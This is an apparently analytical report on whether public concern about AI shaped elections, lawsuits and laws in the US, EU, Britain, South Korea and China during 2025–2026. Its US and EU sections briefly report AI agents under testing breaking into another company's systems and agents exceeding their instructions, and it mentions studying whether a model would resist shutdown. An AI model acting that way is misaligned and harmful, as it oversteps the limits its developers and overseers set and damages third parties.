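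Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026). The company stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry.

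Published totals for this spending vary because they cover different groups and periods.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, through November 6 |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from another tracker |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

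The largest figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026), which attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency. That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million that Stan takes from White's tracker. The remaining gap between $72.3 million and $79 million is probably because the trackers class different groups as AI super PACs.

According to Gage, pro-regulation groups spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and the industry side spent $27.9 million. Much of the money went to a single primary, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York City. Stan reports that the industry network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and wanted to regulate AI.

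### Which candidates won

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were certain to win anyway. White's example is Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC network, whose spokesman said its candidates won 86 of 93 races. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future's record also depends on safe seats. It lost the three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including South Carolina's Senate race, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. Gage reports this as eleven wins out of eleven, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him.

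Nine of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won the Senate. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Party also explains most of the results for the candidates the two large networks supported. The next table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, except those Leading the Future supported in safe seats.

| Party | Backed by Leading the Future | Backed by Public First |
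|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1 of 1 won | 4 of 4 won |
| Republicans | 0 of 3 won | 1 of 5 won |

Candidates' party predicted the results better than which network backed them. Candidates backed by Public First, the safety network, won five of nine races, and those backed by Leading the Future, the industry network, won one of four. But all five Democrats won, whichever network backed them, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the industry network's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the safety network's Republican. Thirteen candidates are too few to rule out a small effect of AI, but there is no sign of a large one in these results.

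Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) examined defeated candidates' records instead of their funding. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of votes and public statements. Showing that voters punished them for supporting AI would require a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats. If most of those were boosters too, a swing against the party would produce the same result. The parties also scored close together on AI safety and far apart only on data centers, so voters who cared about safety had little reason to prefer either one.

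### Data centers, electricity and the exit poll

Voters in ten states decided against the data center industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Teale's *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (2026) also reports one win for the industry, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two. Most measures proposed bans, temporary halts or zoning restrictions.

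The campaigns for these measures were mostly about local effects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI as voters' concerns. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a temporary halt to building them, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports similarly hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. None of these demands concerns how a developer tests its models.

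In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Far fewer people put AI first in the October polls cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Was this the AI election?*. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote (New York Times/Siena), and 3% called AI the country's most important problem (Reuters/Ipsos).

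These results are compatible because the October polls asked respondents for a single issue, while the exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial. In the same NBC exit poll, about 74% said the Iran war was a crucial or major factor (Thies, 2026, *Iran War Was 'Crucial Or Major' Factor For 3 In 4 Voters*). *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that government corruption and the cost of living also outranked AI. The exit poll's question also combined AI with data centers, so its results don't separate voters angry about a new substation from those afraid of human extinction.

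Another October poll, by NBC News, found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue. Reason argues that this figure is misleadingly low, because people's main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, and more voters in the poll named the cost of living than any other concern. This is a good argument that data centers matter in elections, but it also makes the vote weaker evidence about frontier safety, since a voter who wants cheaper electricity might be content with a less carefully tested model.

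Party loyalty also limited how much the issue could change votes. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area but still voted predominantly Republican. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), 93% of Republicans and 98% of Democrats voted for their own party's House candidates. Independents favored Democrats by 56% to 39%. AI could have influenced some of them, but so could the war or prices.

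The evidence from campaign advertising is mixed. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Professional campaigns usually spend money on subjects they think voters care about. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centers, so that the ads no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have run these ads more often in difficult districts.

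Some candidates campaigned on the dangers of frontier models. An ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, won a Senate seat. Wiener won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who sponsored a broad AI law in Colorado. All three could write frontier safety bills even if their voters chose them for other reasons.

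### Whether money cancels opinion

The midterms are some evidence against the objection that AI companies can escape electoral pressure by spending money, whatever the public thinks. Leading the Future started with about $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

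But the industry used little of its money to challenge public opinion directly. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, also found that television and digital ads from both large networks largely avoided AI. The networks seem to have expected that arguing openly for AI would hurt their candidates, which suggests that public opinion constrained them, though mainly in what they said.

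Political spending can also influence legislators without winning elections. White observes that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. A state legislator who saw more than $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Lobbying also bypasses voters, and it helped remove the strictest provisions from the California and New York bills when few people were following the text. Gilens and Page's account fits those negotiations better than it fits the midterms.

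The industry is also divided over regulation. Anthropic has funded the campaign for stricter rules, while OpenAI's president has funded the campaign against them. When pro-regulation groups outspend their rivals, some of the apparent public pressure is one developer's view of how the whole industry should behave, funded by that developer's employees.

### How politicians read the result

Officials respond to what they think an election meant, so the midterms could affect AI law even if AI changed few votes. Two days after the vote, Spicer (2026), a former White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write President Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. His article shows that at least some Republicans now see caution about AI as a way to win votes.

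Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect pressure for results to divide the Democrats, who won with little agreement on AI policy. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar promised to call AI chief executives before Congress if his party took the House. Hearings would cause the companies some embarrassment, but to pass a law restricting frontier models, Democrats would have to agree on a text and get either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

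Voters have also told Congress much more clearly what to do about data centers than about safety testing. Members could show that they had listened by passing a law on electricity prices. If people don't distinguish between data centers and AI safety, Wlezien's model predicts that demand for AI legislation in general would then weaken, which could reduce the public pressure that safety advocates hope to use.

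### Federal action without an election behind it

The federal government changed a release decision most directly in June 2026, five months before the midterms. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes two federal actions from that month. One was an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The other came on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

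No visible change in public opinion preceded these actions. National concern about AI had been nearly flat since 2023, and the widely publicized warnings about rogue agents did not come until September. Officials who act to win votes also usually advertise what they have done, but as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

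The episode shows that a government can change a developer's conduct within days without a new law. Export controls rest on national security powers, which officials can use without asking Congress or waiting for an election. Public opinion may still have mattered. Forcing a popular company to withdraw a popular product is politically risky, and the risk may have been lower because most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. In that case, public concern would have allowed the order but not caused it.

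Electoral motives more plausibly explain what the White House did in the fall. The Super Intelligence Force, which told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December, first met about three weeks before the midterms. Hashim and Irwin report that it commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked for a way to report incidents. The timing fits either concern about voters or a response to the summer's alarming incidents equally well. OpenAI had also shelved a model in September, before anyone had voted.

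### Attorneys general in court

State attorneys general can act faster than legislatures because they can use existing laws. Most attorneys general, including California's, are elected. The link to votes is unusually clear in Florida, where Attorney General James Uthmeier featured his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign ads, as Hashim and colleagues report. He evidently thought the lawsuit would win him support.

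In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They used a consumer-protection argument developed in New Mexico's case against Meta, so they didn't need a new AI law. The suits also match a common public concern, as children's safety online was among the top worries in Annenberg's survey. A developer that expects more such cases has more reason to improve how its chatbot responds to teenagers than to study whether a model would resist shutdown.

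California's suit concerns frontier safety more directly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit therefore targets how a developer contains its models during testing, which voters almost never see.

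Electoral pressure is only one possible reason for the suit. It came 13 days after the midterms, too late to help anyone on the ballot, and an appointed official might also have sued over the attack. But an elected attorney general knows that most residents distrust AI companies, which makes such a case safer to bring. The suit's effect on OpenAI's conduct will depend on the remedy. A court order or settlement that changed how the company isolates its agents during tests would directly link an elected official's action to safer conduct, whereas a fine might only lead the company to budget more for legal costs.

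## Public demand and AI law in the European Union, Britain and South Korea

Public concern alone is probably not enough to produce binding rules on frontier developers. In Pew's 2025 survey, Britons were more than twice as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI. Yet South Korea has binding rules under an AI law that took effect in January 2026, while Britain still has no law aimed at frontier developers. The European Union (EU) has the strictest rules of the three.

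### How general-purpose models entered European law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal covered uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the underlying models. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that policymakers decided to add the models after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But national governments were discussing general-purpose AI by the spring of 2022, and the negotiating position they adopted a week after the launch already included rules for it, so ChatGPT seems to have made an existing idea urgent.

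The best-documented pressure came from experts, officials and companies, although public concern was also rising in many countries at the time. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the law called for a world summit on AI. They were responding to an open letter from researchers and others asking for a six-month pause. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. The Parliament insisted on binding duties and got them in December. Its members had reason to think voters would approve, but there is little sign that they feared losing their seats over AI.

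The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce risks to society at large, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

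The details are in a July 2025 Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote for the Commission. Civil society groups could comment on drafts, but *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organization that promotes responsible AI, criticizes the process as dominated by industry. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

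### Who signed and what they published

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act.

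xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports, and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. A year later it received an F on the AI Safety Index, so a signature is weak evidence of careful conduct.

The law has clearly led to some new disclosures. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data to comply. The effect on safety practices is harder to isolate because developers were already doing much of what is in the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which compared a draft of the Code with company documents, found precedents at five or more companies for most of the safety measures. Twelve companies had also published safety frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating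 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do.

The Code may have done more to inform regulators than the public. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps people assess or reduce the risks. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for clearer guidance on when to publish those summaries and what to include.

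### Enforcement and delay

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information or access to a model, fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, and make it withdraw a model. In the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office says it prefers technical discussions with developers and will use these powers only if discussions fail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of the most powerful models additional questions.

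Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Some of the summer's most alarming incidents happened during testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the law generally exempts such testing, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have punished OpenAI for July's attack on Hugging Face.

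The EU has delayed other parts of the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would also give model developers extra time to update their documentation, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). The final amendments moved the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission explained that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadline. Uuk cites New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had also slowed the law down.

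The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, education and biometric identification, but enforced the frontier rules on time. If Europeans share Americans' worries about jobs and privacy, the postponed rules were the ones closest to what people fear, and a government following the polls would more likely have done the reverse. But the amendments also made the law stricter on a harm that people can understand without an expert's explanation. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026.

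### Britain's missing law

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026 to choose between two statements. Two-thirds (66%) said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development, and 13% said companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulation was higher in Britain than in Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies.

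Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the government still had no statutory power to get access to models. It also identified gaps in the law on pre-release safety evidence, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system.

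British ministers chose to put off the promised AI bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the Trump administration. They also want the industry's investment. Deadlock in Parliament can't explain the delay, because Labour won a large majority, and a British government with one can pass most bills it wants, unlike an American president who faces a divided Congress. The AI minister's September 2026 statement to Parliament on the summer's incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*) covered growth, science and public services before it described agents exceeding their instructions.

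The AI Security Institute may also have made a law seem less urgent. It tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation, so ministers learn about the dangers without having to force companies to take part. Because the testing depends on the companies' continued consent, ministers have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The public clearly wants regulation, but it is much less clear what kind. In the King's College survey, 69% were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, which frontier safety rules do not cover. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that is also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The boldest proposal, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, is to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more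 than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, and that the government called it the wrong approach. These supporters make up only about one in twenty members of the two houses, so Burnham could refuse with little political risk.

### South Korea's early law

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The law's stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. The science ministry presented it as a step toward making the country one of the world's three leading AI powers. Much of the law is about supporting the industry through research, training data and data centers.

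The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label what it produces. Companies that offer AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as medical care or loan decisions, have further duties. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for accidents. The government set the threshold for those duties at 10²⁶ computing operations, which no Korean developer was thought to have reached when the law took effect. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

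Public anger about AI quickly led to a law in South Korea. In August 2024, reports that people were using Telegram to share fake sexual images of schoolgirls and other women caused an outcry. By the end of September, the National Assembly had made it a crime to possess or watch such material. The law punishes people who use AI but does not apply to the developers of the models.

### Where law came, and when

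| | European Union | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2025 | 29% (Germany) to 50% (Italy) | 39% | 16% |
| Binding safety duties on frontier developers | Since August 2025 | None | Since January 2026, for the largest systems |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover | None | About $20,000 |
| Leading developers at home | Mistral | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Naver, LG |

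AI laws did not come where public concern was highest, and the order of events doesn't suggest that public opinion led to them either. The EU proposed its law before concern jumped in 2023 and added the duties for AI models during that jump. ChatGPT could have prompted both the concern and the duties, since voters and officials saw it at the same time. South Korea passed its law without much general worry about AI. The law could in principle have reassured people before Pew surveyed them, but the survey began only weeks after the Assembly's vote and a year before the law took effect. Britain has had both public concern and the promise of a law, but it has not passed one.

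AI laws are probably easier to pass where there are few frontier developers, because the costs fall mainly on foreign companies. Two of the three governments that resisted the EU's model rules had a national developer to protect, and South Korea chose a threshold that spared its own companies. But having few developers isn't enough to produce binding law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, none of which is home to a frontier developer by its definition. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the study other than the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

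Enforcement is harder from abroad. Schwab and colleagues point out that these governments must deal with companies they can't license or tax, so their main leverage is access to their market. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, while South Korea's would be negligible. Europe's leverage also has political limits. Bertuzzi quotes an Irish member of the European Parliament who fears that the US government will treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The US government faces no such obstacle with its own companies, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

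### How a European rule can change a product elsewhere

A rule can affect people far outside the place that made it if companies find it easier to follow it everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. A developer that wants to stay in Europe will apply a European rule worldwide if

r < s

where r is the extra cost of following the rule outside Europe and s is the cost of maintaining a separate version for Europe. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* explains that many multinationals applied the EU's privacy law to all their operations because managing different rules in different countries was less efficient.

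Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether European AI rules also change what developers do outside Europe. Skeptics say the effect elsewhere is small because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. Others argue that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customizing a model for each market is expensive.

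Anthropic's text watermark is a case of a European rule changing a product worldwide. The AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content from August 2026, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company adopted the watermark to comply. When several words would fit equally well, a secret key helps determine which one Claude picks, leaving a pattern that readers can't notice but the company can detect. Anthropic applied the watermark globally because it had no durable way to limit it by region, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that it covers every country where Claude is available. The watermark also costs almost nothing to run, which gives the company little reason to build a regional version. Anthropic says it is still evaluating other approaches, so the global effect could end if limiting the watermark to Europe becomes easier.

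A watermark helps people recognize AI text but doesn't make a model less dangerous. There is no equally clear public evidence that a developer changed its safety tests or safeguards worldwide because of the EU.

Broader evidence of a Brussels effect is thin. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of those that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the act:

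2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

That is about 3% of the sample. Many of the 96 may sell in Europe and have to obey the law anyway, and mentioning a law in a corporate report doesn't show that a company changed its behavior. Few governments have moved to copy the act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had already passed two AI laws along European lines and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

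European rules may have a more immediate effect on release decisions within Europe. Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced models could arrive there a few weeks late while companies finish compliance work. If a company uses those weeks to fix a flaw in the model itself, users elsewhere will benefit too, but only after they have been using the flawed version.

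## How the Chinese state filters public concern

Chinese citizens can't vote out national leaders who ignore their worries about AI, and they have few independent groups to campaign for them. Officials still have reasons to listen, because complaints show them where anger is building and the Communist Party judges local officials partly on how much protest happens in their area. But officials choose which worries to act on, and their actions may not target the companies that build AI models.

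### How a complaint becomes a rule

A mother in China who worries that her son talks only to a chatbot can probably complain on a county government website, since most counties run one for complaints. Staff typically send regular summaries to the county's two top officials. If she posts elsewhere online, censors decide whether her posts stay up. If regulators in Beijing hear of enough similar cases and consider the problem acceptable to address, they can write a rule, make companies register their products or send inspectors.

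The authorities can also call in a company's executives. Cases that Yaqiu Wang describes suggest that executives have good reason to act on official hints. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after criticizing financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta, which they eventually blocked. Private instructions leave little trace, so the state probably influences developers more than its written rules suggest.

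### What censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether Chinese censors aim to delete criticism of the state or anything that might bring people together outside the government's control, even if it praises the government.

In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then repeatedly checked which had been deleted. It collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and the researchers analyzed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, usually within a day.

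The researchers then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. They measured how much harder censors worked during a burst:

censorship magnitude = share of posts removed during the burst − share removed at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events that could lead to collective action, such as protests, but −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. In three cases of unrest or dissent, censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side, whichever side they took. They removed about 10% of such posts on three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy. Censors left up a furious attack on the officials of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, but removed a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and defended the government.

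One of the most heavily censored subjects was a nonpolitical one, a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. People were acting on a false rumor that the iodine in salt protects against radiation. Censors seem to have been worried about the crowds rather than any opinion people were expressing.

The study could not count posts that people were too afraid to write or that software blocked before publication. Its evidence comes from the year before Xi Jinping took power, and he has since dismantled many independent groups. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of Chinese media censorship, contrasts the collective-action explanation with the researcher Tai's view that the party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. The deletion of Lao Dongyan's posts about surveillance fits Tai's view better, because she was criticizing a policy rather than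 organizing a protest.

### Which complaints officials answer

Researchers can also study what officials fear and tolerate by looking at which complaints they answer. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request for help on the websites of 2,103 of China's 2,869 counties. The request came from an invented man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. He said his neighborhood committee had told him he was not eligible for Dibao, a minimum-income payment, and he asked the county for help.

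The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The reply rates below combine the rate for the basic request with the estimated effect of each addition.

| Version of the request | Counties | Reply rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 519 | 32% | |
| Adds that others are in the same position and may act together | 525 | 42% | +10 points |
| Adds that he will report the problem to higher officials | 531 | 40% | +8 points |
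| Adds that he is a loyal, long-standing party member | 528 | 36% | +4 points, possibly chance |

The hint of collective action also raised the share of counties that replied publicly, from 21% to about 31%. Officials may have wanted the writer's neighbors to see that the county was paying attention.

Most counties ignored the request even when it contained a threat. The researchers counted any non-automatic reply, even a request for more details, so the experiment measured whether officials answered, not whether they would have paid. It still shows that pressure from below and fear of superiors can each make Chinese officials more responsive.

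Together, the two studies suggest that the prospect of collective action leads censors to delete posts and officials to answer complaints. A worry about AI could therefore disappear from the Chinese internet and still affect policy.

### What carries over to AI

If AI policy works the same way, officials would probably respond more to problems that give many people the same grievance at once, such as layoffs or harm to children, than to general unease about AI, which rarely leads to protests.

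But neither study looked at AI or measured whether complaints changed a national rule. A county clerk gives up very little by explaining a welfare program, while a national regulator who restricts chatbots may slow an industry that the leadership wants to grow. The unemployed man also knows he has a problem, whereas members of the public can't tell whether a developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities.

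The last step, from officials to companies, may work better for AI than for most industries. King and colleagues explain that Chinese internet companies do much of the censoring themselves, because the authorities can fine or close those that don't follow guidelines. Some of these companies, including Baidu and Tencent, now build AI models. They had years of practice turning official priorities into product changes before they had to control what chatbots say.

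### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July. The regulator's first reason for the rules, in its official explanation (2023), was to carry out Xi's instructions and the party leadership's decisions. It then listed problems that affect ordinary people: false information, misuse of personal data, data security and discrimination.

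Public complaints may have helped put those problems on the list, but there is little sign that they prompted the draft. The Fuzhou fraud case that police publicized, for example, came to light a month after the draft. The instruction that the regulator quoted also came after the draft, from a Politburo meeting on April 28 that called for developing general-purpose AI, encouraging innovation and guarding against risks.

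That instruction fits the way the rules changed. PwC's Chinese-language briefing *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) reports that the final version incorporated comments from many parties and added articles to promote innovation. It also dropped the draft's fines and regulators' power to end a service permanently. Regulators would first tell a company to correct the problem, and suspend its service if it refused or the violation was serious. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) links the softer version to the leadership's desire for economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

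Developers did have to change their preparations for launching a public chatbot. Zhang and colleagues note that developers must register a model and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. These criteria are close to what King and colleagues found censors worried about in 2011. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to check, including discrimination and violations of individual rights as well as forbidden content.

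The main gap for frontier safety is that the final rules (2023) exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without having to comply.

### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labeling rules also began with officials' worry about order. In 2019, the Cyberspace Administration's explanation of its rules for online audio and video warned that people could use deepfakes to endanger national security, undermine social stability, disrupt public order and violate others' rights, listing the violation of rights last. A regulation on "deep synthesis," in force since January 2023, requires conspicuous labels on AI-generated content. Singer and colleagues think the immediate priority behind these rules was "content security," meaning protection of the party-controlled information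 environment.

Ordinary people benefit too, since a label can expose a fake video of a relative asking for money. In requiring labels, the state acted on a concern it shared with the public. But the regulation also makes providers verify users' real identities, which does nothing to ease the worry, which many Chinese people had expressed in polls by 2018, that AI threatened their privacy.

### Companion chatbots and children

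Public concern more plausibly influenced the rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. In a 2025 survey of over 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to talk to AI and not to real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Xinhua also reports that worries about emotional dependency fueled calls for tighter regulation. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in a commentary on the draft rules that media reports of extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent.

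The Cyberspace Administration published that draft on December 27, 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that it provoked heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists and commentary from independent media. The final rules came out on April 10, 2026, and took effect on July 15.

As in 2023, the final rules were narrower than the draft, which covered any service that simulated a human personality and interacted with people emotionally. That might have included customer service bots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final rules cover only ongoing emotional interaction and expressly exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research. They therefore don't cover most business uses of a frontier model.

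Within that narrower field, the rules require substantial changes to products. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must identify minors and move them into a minors' mode that limits their time and lets parents block particular characters and see summaries of use. If a user of any age seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users how long they have been chatting.

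Companies must assess the safety of a companion service before launching it and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments cover how the company handles training data, extreme emotional situations and complaints. They are much closer to safety testing than a label is, but they don't test whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

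On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced they were suspending the "AI agent features" of their AI apps, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the rules, although they may also have had commercial reasons. If the rules did prompt the decision, officials acting on a widely shared worry led three of China's largest AI companies to suspend a product feature.

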